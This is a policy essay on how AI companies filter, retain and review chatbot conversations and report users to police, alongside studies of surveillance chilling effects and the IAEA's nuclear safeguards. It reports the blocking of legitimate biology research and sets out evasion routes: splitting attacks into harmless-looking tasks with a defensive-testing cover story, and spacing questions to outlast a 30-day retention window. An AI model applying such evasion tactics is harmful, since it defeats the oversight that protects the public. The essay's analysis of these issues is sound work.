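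*Inside Baseball* concludes that an enforcement machine should count as the rule itself, rather than an approximation of it, and that designers should therefore ask how people experience the machine. This is persuasive for baseball. The game's rules define a strike, and if players, umpires and fans are content with a flat zone, no fact outside the game makes them wrong. The argument is partly true of speed limits, since a council could have chosen 45 instead of 40, but a faster car is more dangerous to a child who steps into the road, whatever limit the council sets.

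The argument mostly fails for pandemic weapons. Whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen is a fact about biology, so a filter that all its users found fair could still let a dangerous answer through. A company that adjusted its filter until the complaints stopped, as the league did with its strike zone, would hear only from people it had wrongly blocked. It would need expert testers to find the attacks it had missed.

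The challenge system is a more useful model, although a weapons filter would have to block first and leave any appeal to a person. In baseball, an umpire makes the call and cameras check it if a team challenges. That order works because a wrong call affects only one pitch and the cameras can correct it within seconds. Baseball also limits failed challenges to stop teams from wasting time, but copying that limit would need care, because a virologist who had lost two appeals might still be right about the third.

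## AI companies' monitoring in practice

The leading AI companies filter and review the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, under rules that they write themselves and revise every few months. Anthropic has described its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in particular detail. It released the model on June 9, 2026, and within a week withdrew both it and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had told the US Treasury Secretary he was worried that users could jailbreak both models. An administration official accused Anthropic of releasing the models despite knowing they could be jailbroken, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Until the company restored the models, every customer lost access to them, including people who had never asked about viruses or hacking.

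### What Anthropic blocks on Fable 5

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives two reasons for expanding them to cover most of biology and chemistry. The company was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real science. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

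The classifiers also covered hacking and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. At launch, the older Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Anthropic said this affected under 5 per cent of sessions, although the share was presumably far higher for virologists.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules, which also apply to the later versions 5.1 and 5.2.

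| Request to a Fable model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Building malware or other tools for hacking | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A few kinds of advanced AI development, such as designing AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Nobody gets an answer |

Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Even so, the category Anthropic blocks outright is an odd choice, because blocking it protects the company's own product more directly than it protects the public. Anthropic defends the block by saying that people who copy Claude could release its abilities without any safeguards.

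The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A hospital manager who asks for a summary of forty documents could be switched to Opus because one of them discusses a toxin.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text), a question of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. Someone who sent 100,000 variations of a forbidden question would pay $2,000, which might deter a prankster but not a government. Customers whose harmless questions are refused by mistake also pay, although Anthropic limits the charge to categories in which it says such mistakes are rarest.

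### How long conversations are kept and who reads them

Some attacks can't be detected from any single message. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers had broken the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they were testing defences. A company can find patterns like this only if it keeps conversations long enough to compare them.

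Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable and Mythos for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, because the company was already storing ordinary customers' conversations. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated system flags one, a reviewer from a small approved group may open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them, so wrongly flagged conversations may be kept longer than most.

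A company that stores conversations for thirty days can spot a burst of jailbreak attempts, but a weapons project could take years. Someone who asked one important question every six weeks would never have two of them in storage at once. Companies that stored conversations for longer would catch more slow plots, but they would also expose more private work to thieves, courts and curious employees.

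Many businesses would not accept even 30 days. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that companies with sensitive information found the models difficult to use under this rule. In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a month after OpenAI announced a similar system. Anthropic's plan lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that when the software flags something, the alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it.

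This arrangement protects privacy well, and it should work against a rogue employee at an honest company. It would fail if the customer were a front for the attackers, who would then receive the alerts about themselves. Anthropic restricts the scheme to eligible organisations, so its safety depends on how carefully Anthropic checks them. Large firms got this concession because they could threaten to take their business elsewhere, which gave them bargaining power that individual subscribers lack.

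### Researchers who cannot get an answer

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions when Fable 5 launched. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which made the model more useful for interpreting laboratory results, learning biology and treating patients, but the company acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

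Professional biologists have a different complaint from patients whom the classifier flags by mistake. When the classifier diverts a virologist's question to the weaker model, it is working as Anthropic intended, because the company has decided to withhold the whole subject. Anthropic's own example of the kind of research this could hinder is the development of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today might have to rely on the weaker model.

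The filters also hindered people checking Anthropic's claims. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. Safety testing depends on such outsiders, so a provider needs a way to give them access before it releases a model.

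A user who disagrees with a block can rewrite the question, try a weaker model or press "Send feedback". Anthropic uses this feedback to improve its classifiers, which may help later users, but the person who sent it does not receive an answer or a ruling. By contrast, users whose accounts Anthropic has closed can appeal.

### Wider access for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI let some security specialists bypass their ordinary filters. Anthropic began with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The company later opened a Cyber Verification Program to applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to the program and compares it to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which Liu had also enrolled.

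Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic promised them a scheme when it launched Fable 5 and has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, with safeguards that permit more biological work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is working with the US government to set up access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists are still limited to Opus.

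These schemes make sense because the blocking threshold depends on how much an answer is worth to the user. If an answer is worth $1,000 to an ordinary user, it should be blocked when the chance that it leads to a $1 billion attack exceeds about one in a million. If it is worth $100,000 to a vaccine laboratory, the threshold rises to about one in 10,000. The laboratory should therefore get more answers even if its staff are no more trustworthy than anyone else.

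A trained virologist who turned to violence would be much more likely to succeed than a novice. Even after vetting a laboratory, a provider should therefore keep checking its account for unusual requests. It should also be wary of treating a famous employer as proof of good intentions. Independent researchers and small laboratories in poor countries may do legitimate work but lack paperwork that an American company recognises.

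### Filters that spread to other purposes

In June 2026, readers of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, noticed that if someone used Fable 5 for certain kinds of advanced AI development, a less capable model would answer without the user being told. This restriction was unrelated to biology or hacking. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the protests that followed. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the development of AI by AI, it should stop using its best model for that work and give everyone else access to it.

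Anthropic apologised for the secrecy and agreed to tell users about each switch. It kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude. It also said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. These aims may be reasonable, but one is commercial and the other concerns rivalry between states. The filters used to pursue them grew out of a system for blocking help with biological weapons.

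This is a mild case of function creep, because the restriction affected few people and Anthropic had disclosed it, if only deep in a long document. It shows that once software reads every request and can divert some of them, adding a forbidden subject takes little more than new rules and training data. A city, by contrast, has to buy more cameras to photograph more cars. Auditors should therefore be able to see the full list of subjects that a company filters, and the company should have to explain each addition.

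Governments may push for other uses. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to Claude because it objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and contractors. Anthropic is fighting the decision, but a smaller company might have given in.

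Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* makes a more dramatic accusation, based on an investigation by *The American Prospect*. Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". A security manager had also described helping executives avoid a demonstration by using Samdesk, an outside risk-detection service, to learn that protesters had changed its time.

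The evidence here doesn't fully support the headline. Many large companies watch for protests near their staff, and nothing here shows that Anthropic searched its users' conversations for activists. The worry is that it could. A company that tracks its critics and also stores many people's private chatbot conversations should keep the team that does the tracking separate from the team that handles the conversations, and let an outsider confirm this.

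### The Florida arrest

Early on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next message that worried investigators, about twenty hours later, mentioned a new gun. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) adds that she called the situation a "last chance".

According to the arrest report, as summarised in *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human team read them because they were so severe, then told the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge filed on September 30, and the court set her arraignment for November 2. The sheriff said the woman had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic did not comment publicly on the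 case, so this account of its review comes from the police.

If the report is accurate, sending someone to check on her was reasonable, because she had named a target and then mentioned a weapon. The felony charge is harder to justify. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* explains that the law applies to threats made in a way that lets another person view them. She may have thought that only a machine would read hers, and the sheriff's office learned of them only because Anthropic passed them on. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone writing in what she thought was a diary could argue that she saw no such risk. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic tells users in its policies that it may share their data with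 the police.

How much harm a report does also depends on whether police respond with a conversation or a felony charge, which a reviewer deciding whether to report a user cannot control. *Felony or free speech* (2022), by the local broadcaster WINK News, examined a Florida law that Lee County had used to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020. One boy said he was handcuffed and charged with a felony at the end of fifth grade for texting a joke to a friend.

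Anthropic's published rules give its reviewers broad discretion over when to disclose user information. Its policy on government requests allows disclosure without a court order in an emergency involving imminent death or physical harm. But its privacy policy, in force since September 10, allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, even if the harm isn't imminent. A plan to smash a shop's windows might qualify.

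Another report to the police, in August 2026, concerned a possible threat to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The San Francisco Standard*, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle, and he named Amodei as his target. Anthropic closed his account and told the police the following Tuesday morning. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

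Anthropic had to take the threat seriously. According to the *Standard*, days later guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But a delay of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic also gave the police no transcripts, so they had to rely on the alleged target's account of what the man had written. When a company reports a threat against itself, the police should see the relevant messages but not the rest of the conversation.

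Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counts at least three chatbot conversations that had reached the police since August. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published its threshold for reporting users, how quickly its reviewers act, or what happens to the conversations they decide not to report. Publishing an exact threshold might help attackers avoid it, but Anthropic could say, without that risk, how many users it reported each year, how many of them the police charged, and how many turned out to be harmless.

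### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack but decided not to tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April 2026.

If OpenAI had reported every user who wrote about violence, it would probably have reported far more harmless people than future attackers. Suppose that its reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts a year, and ten of these belong to future attackers. If they report the 200 most alarming, they might catch five of the ten. To be sure of catching the other five, they would have to report the remaining 9,800 accounts, nearly all of which belong to novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. The police would also have to recognise the five among them.

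OpenAI's staff had thought the account serious enough to close, so the company had more to go on than a single angry message. The ban left the company unable to see what the user was doing without reducing the danger to anyone nearby, and the same person later used a second account. When reviewers close an account over violence but don't report it, they should at least record why, so that a second reviewer could check the decision. This would take little work and affect only people whom the company already considers dangerous enough to ban.

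### What the law asks of providers

American law mostly lets AI companies decide whether to report a dangerous user to the police. The Stored Communications Act lets communications providers give the police a customer's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a catastrophe that has already caused harm and a developer's loss of control over a model, but not a user's threat against a school.

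Governments have also gone to court. TechSpot reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harms that allegedly included a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September, British Columbia was reported to be suing them too, claiming that OpenAI could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether a report to the police in June 2025 would have led them to stop the Tumbler Ridge attack in February 2026.

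The lawsuits still give companies a reason to report more people. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent before a crime may face great liability. He also expects pressure on AI companies to report people who should not be targets. If a missed attack would cost a company $100 million and a wrongful report would cost it $1,000 in staff time, the threshold formula implies that it would report any user whose chance of attacking exceeded about one in 100,000. If a wrongful report also costs the innocent user $50,000 in legal fees and lost work, the threshold should be about one in 2,000.

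One model for a legal duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty was narrow, and therapists usually know their patients, whereas an AI company's reviewer may have only a transcript and no way to tell whether the user is describing a real plan or writing fiction.

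American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, and they face fines if they don't. The national clearinghouse received about 36 million reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. A similar duty to report violent talk in chatbot conversations could produce an even larger share of useless reports, because most such talk is lawful, whereas the images are illegal in themselves. A better law would impose a narrower duty, limited to specific, credible threats to life, and would protect companies from lawsuits over careful decisions to report or not.

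### Models that nobody monitors

In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that one company's vigilance can prevent the next attack when people can use so many other chatbots. Some of these are open-weight models, whose makers cannot see how they are used.

The best open-weight models are months behind the best hosted ones. If an open-weight model matches Fable 5's biological ability eight months after Fable 5's release, attackers could use that ability without any monitoring by February 2027. Until then, filters on hosted models keep the most capable help away from most attackers. After that, the filters protect only against the extra help that newer hosted models can give. If filters stop 90 per cent of the attackers who use hosted models, but 40 per cent of attackers use an open-weight model, the filters stop only 54 per cent of all attackers.

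Developers can reduce this danger without monitoring anyone by leaving the most dangerous biology out of an open-weight model's training data. An attacker would then have to find the missing papers and supply them to the model, which is harder for a novice than asking a question. But this works only if every developer of a capable model does the same.

A government could instead forbid companies to release the weights of models that fail a safety test. Officials would need to inspect models before release, which would affect a few dozen companies and hardly intrude on anyone else. Enforcement becomes harder when a company in another country ignores the rule or someone steals the weights, which are files that people can copy in hours. To suppress a banned model after its release, the authorities would have to search file-sharing sites, then private messages, and eventually people's own computers.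 The ban might also face a legal challenge as a prior restraint.

Advanced chips are much easier to control than files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that can prove how much computation a developer used for training, which other chips they were connected to, and which country they are in. The strictest proposal, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless it held a valid licence. A government could then refuse to renew the chip licences of a company that trained a forbidden model.

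These checks could be narrow at first. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres, and very few companies can make them. O'Gara and colleagues want governance to focus on the handful of developers that train the largest models, and to leave start-ups and academic researchers alone. They also accept that the chips would need protection against tampering by attackers as capable as governments.

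The narrow version would soon stop being effective if training became cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After four years it would take about 1,200 chips, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time the rules would cover more people who were doing nothing dangerous.

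Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A single server can run many large models, and a gaming computer can run smaller ones. Chip checks aimed at training would therefore miss someone who had downloaded a dangerous model and was asking it questions at home. To find them, regulators would need chips in ordinary computers to report what was being run, or cloud companies to inspect their customers' activity. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and they want privacy protections built into the hardware. Such protections might hide the contents of a training run while proving its size, but they would help much less with home users, because regulators can't tell from size alone whether a question is about a weapon or homework.

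Inspecting large training runs and testing the most capable models before anyone releases their weights would be more sensible than monitoring home computers. This would let some attackers use unmonitored models, but using chips to monitor every private machine would come close to Bostrom's panopticon, in which everyone wears a surveillance device called a "freedom tag".

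## Studies of how people behave when they know they are watched

Monitoring could have a chilling effect on lawful behaviour even if the software never made a mistake. The best-known test of this used Wikipedia.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that showed the agency was collecting internet communications on a vast scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016), a legal scholar, examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He took the words that the Department of Homeland Security listed under "terrorism" for monitoring social media and found 48 matching articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

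Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or about 19 per cent. Since readership might have been falling anyway, Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

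views = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀)

Here t is the month, t₀ is the month of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The sudden jump is c, and the change in the monthly trend is d.

Penney estimated an immediate drop of about 995,000 views, or a third of May's total. One article, "Hamas", distorted this figure because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24 per cent, and monthly views, which had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the drop, fell by about 26,000 a month after it.

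Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent at the same time, which leaves a drop of about nine percentage points specific to the terrorism articles. Penney also found that views of infrastructure articles, such as "bridge", which should not worry anyone, fell by only 2 per cent. The comparison with articles about domestic security agencies is less clear. After Penney removed two articles with extreme spikes, views of the rest fell by 19 per cent, against 26 per cent for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. Correcting for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the last month's reduced the drop to 7 per cent for the security agency articles, but only to 25 per cent for the terrorism articles. The apparent size of the chilling effect therefore depends a good deal on statistical choices.

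### The government's statistician replies

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney as an expert witness. The Department of Justice hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that Penney had specified when the change in the model would occur. Total views, excluding "Hamas", peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling before Snowden's disclosures. When Salzberg moved the break from June to May, the model showed a reversal there too. This is a serious criticism because readers may have been losing interest in terrorism as the bombing faded from the news.

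Salzberg also pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and argued that the disclosures could not have caused those declines. This argument is less persuasive, because views vary with the news and the peaks would be scattered even if the disclosures had frightened readers away. If the peaks had fallen at random, about 26 would have come in the 17 months before the disclosures, but 37 did. Readership was lower after the disclosures, whatever the reason.

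By 2015–2018, views had returned to roughly their earlier level, which Salzberg took as evidence against a lasting chill. But those later counts covered all devices. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that Penney's covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Some of the recovery may therefore be due to the inclusion of phones, and the move to phones may account for some of the slow decline Penney found. A gradual switch would not explain a sudden drop in one month.

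In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney accused Salzberg of choosing unsuitable examples, such as "Nigeria" and "Iran", which hardly anyone considered sensitive. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June 2013 and then fell. People would also look up these articles after a bombing. Views of "ammonium nitrate" nearly tripled in April 2013, when a fertiliser explosion in Texas killed 15 people days after the attack in Boston. Penney replaced that month's figure with the average of the neighbouring months and still found a drop in June.

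Other studies of the same period suggest a smaller effect. Penney cites research by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney also cites Sören Preibusch's study of Bing users, who took more care over privacy at first, though the change "faded quickly". Together with the Wikipedia figures, these studies make a modest chilling effect likely, but it is doubtful that the effect is permanent. None of them can show how the effect was distributed among users. A 5 per cent fall could mean that everyone searched for these terms slightly less, or that most people changed nothing while a few immigrants and activists stopped altogether.

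### Surveys and experiments

People report much larger effects when researchers ask them directly. Penney (2017) described hypothetical situations to internet users, including government surveillance and a personal legal threat, and they overwhelmingly said that these would make them speak less or choose their words more carefully. Bedi distrusts such answers in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (2021), because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour and may want to present themselves in a certain way.

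Bedi instead asked 318 people to write a scathing review of a bad meal. One group had no restrictions, another had a list of ten forbidden words, and a third had a broad ban on foul, racially charged or offensive language. Anyone who broke the rules would lose a $2 payment. In a trial run without restrictions, nobody had used language the rules would forbid, so any change in the reviews would be a chilling effect. Under the broad ban, positive words rose from about 1.7 to 2.5 per cent of the text, while negative words stayed about the same. A separate group of 146 people read some of the reviews and were equally unwilling to eat at the restaurants, whichever rule the reviewer had been given.

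Because Bedi assigned the rules at random, the broad ban almost certainly caused the change in wording. But the experiment tested rules about language, not surveillance, and nobody risked more than $2. It was also poorly suited to detecting silence, the most important chilling effect, because participants had to write something to get paid. Penney describes another experiment, by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. But participants chose whether to accept that risk, so the most cautious people may have avoided it.

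Effects outside the laboratory can be stronger. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online*, followed 9,818 Twitter accounts and found that people tweeted less after an automated copyright system had acted against them. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research on Hong Kong, where Twitter users deleted accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law. It also presents a mathematical model in which people censor themselves more as surveillance increases, punishments become more severe and the authorities tolerate less. The evidence roughly fits this model, since people changed a few words to protect $2 but deleted old posts and accounts to avoid prison. However, the studies' methods differ too much to establish a precise relationship.

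### What people tell chatbots

Many people discuss private matters with chatbots, which suggests that fear of monitoring does not strongly inhibit them. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health and over a third their finances. The survey leaves out people who avoid ChatGPT because of privacy worries, and it cannot show what users would have said if they had felt completely safe.

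Interviews help explain the candour. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), users of companion chatbots said a bot was safer than a friend because it would not gossip. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, although a few kept to text because they feared revealing too much aloud. People are more guarded when they can picture the reader. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of shared AI accounts, some people avoided subjects or toned down their questions because a sibling or friend might see them.

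Fear of the authorities appears mostly among people with particular reason for it. Nine of the women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried about government access to conversations about subjects like abortion. One imagined software combining certain words with an internet address in Texas. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, found that some valued chatbots as a refuge from human judgement. Others hid their identity from chatbots, including one who feared a link to a government "trying to track transgender people". Among people who used chatbots for mental health, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) found one who kept her prompts "super anonymous" and others who regarded data collection as inevitable. These interviews show what people fear and why, but the samples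 are too small to show how common the fears are.

People may be candid with chatbots partly because they don't know who can read their chats. In August 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* reported that 32 per cent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals, while only 25 per cent of respondents knew that the police could obtain their chats with a subpoena. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the woman arrested in Florida also seems to have treated Claude as a diary.

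None of these studies measured what users do after learning that a company may report them to the police. Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether the public wants companies to report users. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai described an angry reaction online, but people content with a policy seldom post about it. A useful poll would have to mention that companies would report some innocent people. Most respondents would presumably want a company to report someone planning a massacre, but fewer might agree if they heard that reviewers would report ten harmless people for each dangerous one.

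### Penney and Schneier on social progress

Penney and Bruce Schneier have since made a much larger claim. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, an essay published on Schneier on Security in July 2026, they predict that AI systems will soon notice even jaywalking and littering, identify the culprit and impose a fine on the spot. They argue that people living under such systems will become more conformist, and that this will end the kind of experimentation that changed attitudes to marijuana and same-sex relationships. Some steps of this argument have much more evidence behind them than others.

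| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI will make it possible to punish almost every petty offence at once | A forecast. The essay describes a Chinese debtor whose face and name a surveillance system put on a billboard, which is a long way from fining every litterer. |
| People who know they are watched censor themselves | Good evidence of some effect, but its size and duration are in dispute. |
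| The chill grows when surveillance is more personal, more uncertain and backed by more authority | Some. Broad rules changed wording more than specific ones in Bedi's experiment, and people say that personal legal threats would affect them more than general laws. |
| People will stop experimenting with forbidden ways of life | Very little. The studies measured reading, posting and wording over months or a few years. |
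| Social progress becomes impossible | None. No study has followed a society for long enough. |

The last step is too strong. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King, and the civil rights movement still won its greatest victories. Penney and Schneier would answer that the FBI's wiretaps and paper index cards look archaic beside AI, which can read everyone's messages. That is a good reason to expect a bigger chilling effect, but people also resist surveillance they resent, and Ontario's drivers got speed cameras banned. Movements that depend on secrecy, such as the one that sheltered fugitive slaves, would be in the most danger.

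The essay is about governments that enforce every rule, so it does not directly count against a company that checks only for users seeking help with weapons of mass destruction. It would apply if the company also began checking for other offences, or if users believed it had.

### Would monitoring only for weapons chill less?

Some evidence suggests that people who know exactly what is off limits are less likely to avoid everything near it. Penney's readers seem to have distinguished between subjects, since they kept reading about bridges after June 2013. In Bedi's experiment, the broad ban had a clear effect on how many positive words people used, but the list of ten forbidden words had almost none.

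But a narrow system might still discourage lawful reading about the weapons themselves. "Biological weapon" and "chemical weapon" were among the six most sensitive topics in Penney's ratings, with scores of about 2.6 and 2.5 out of 5. Most people would lose little, but voters need to understand these weapons to judge what governments do about them, and a student who is afraid to ask about them may never become a vaccine researcher.

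The larger difficulty is that users cannot see what a company's software looks for. The NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013, so if people changed their behaviour then, it was because they had read about the collection. A company that narrowed its monitoring would therefore reduce the chilling effect only if users heard about the change and believed it. They have reason to doubt it, because the chatbot cases in the news mostly involve ordinary threats of violence, and a reader could fairly conclude that reviewers look for much more than pandemic weapons.

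The response to a flagged question probably matters as much as the list of subjects that trigger a flag. In an experiment described in Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, some people posted less and expressed fewer emotions just because they knew someone was monitoring their social media. A filter could cover the same weapons by refusing questions without showing them to anyone, which gives users less to fear than a system that may send the police.

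An AI company could measure the difference by applying a weapons-only policy to one randomly chosen group of users and its ordinary policy to another, telling each group plainly which policy applied, and counting how many people asked about lawful but sensitive subjects such as abortion or immigration. If 2 per cent of users normally asked such a question each week, the company would need about 73,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 1.8 per cent. That is far more people than most academics can recruit, but a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's users. However, the company's software would have to read all of both groups' conversations to count the questions.

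## Controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a model for AI

Governments have tried for decades to stop anyone from secretly making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They mainly control materials and the companies that supply them, which affects far fewer people than reading everybody's messages would. These controls have had serious failures, and not all of them would work for AI.

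### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors work much like accountants. A plant reports how much plutonium or enriched uranium it held at the start of a period, how much came in and went out, and how much is left. Inspectors check the books, measure some of the material themselves and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

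material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If nothing is missing and every measurement is exact, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is zero. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors also have a deadline, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's goal for highly enriched uranium was to detect such a loss within one month. The goal for low-enriched uranium is a year, because it needs much more processing.

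Small measurement errors can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 0.5 per cent, or 40 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reaches about 130 kg, or 16 significant quantities. Monthly balances with the same percentage error would give them the same chance of detecting a loss of about 11 kg in a single month, but twelve tests a year would carry a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has opened a container.

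Safeguards cameras point at nuclear material, so they record very little of anyone's private life. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per site. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had agreements meant for countries with little nuclear material.

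Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme. Many states have since agreed to give inspectors more information and access to more places. Detection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

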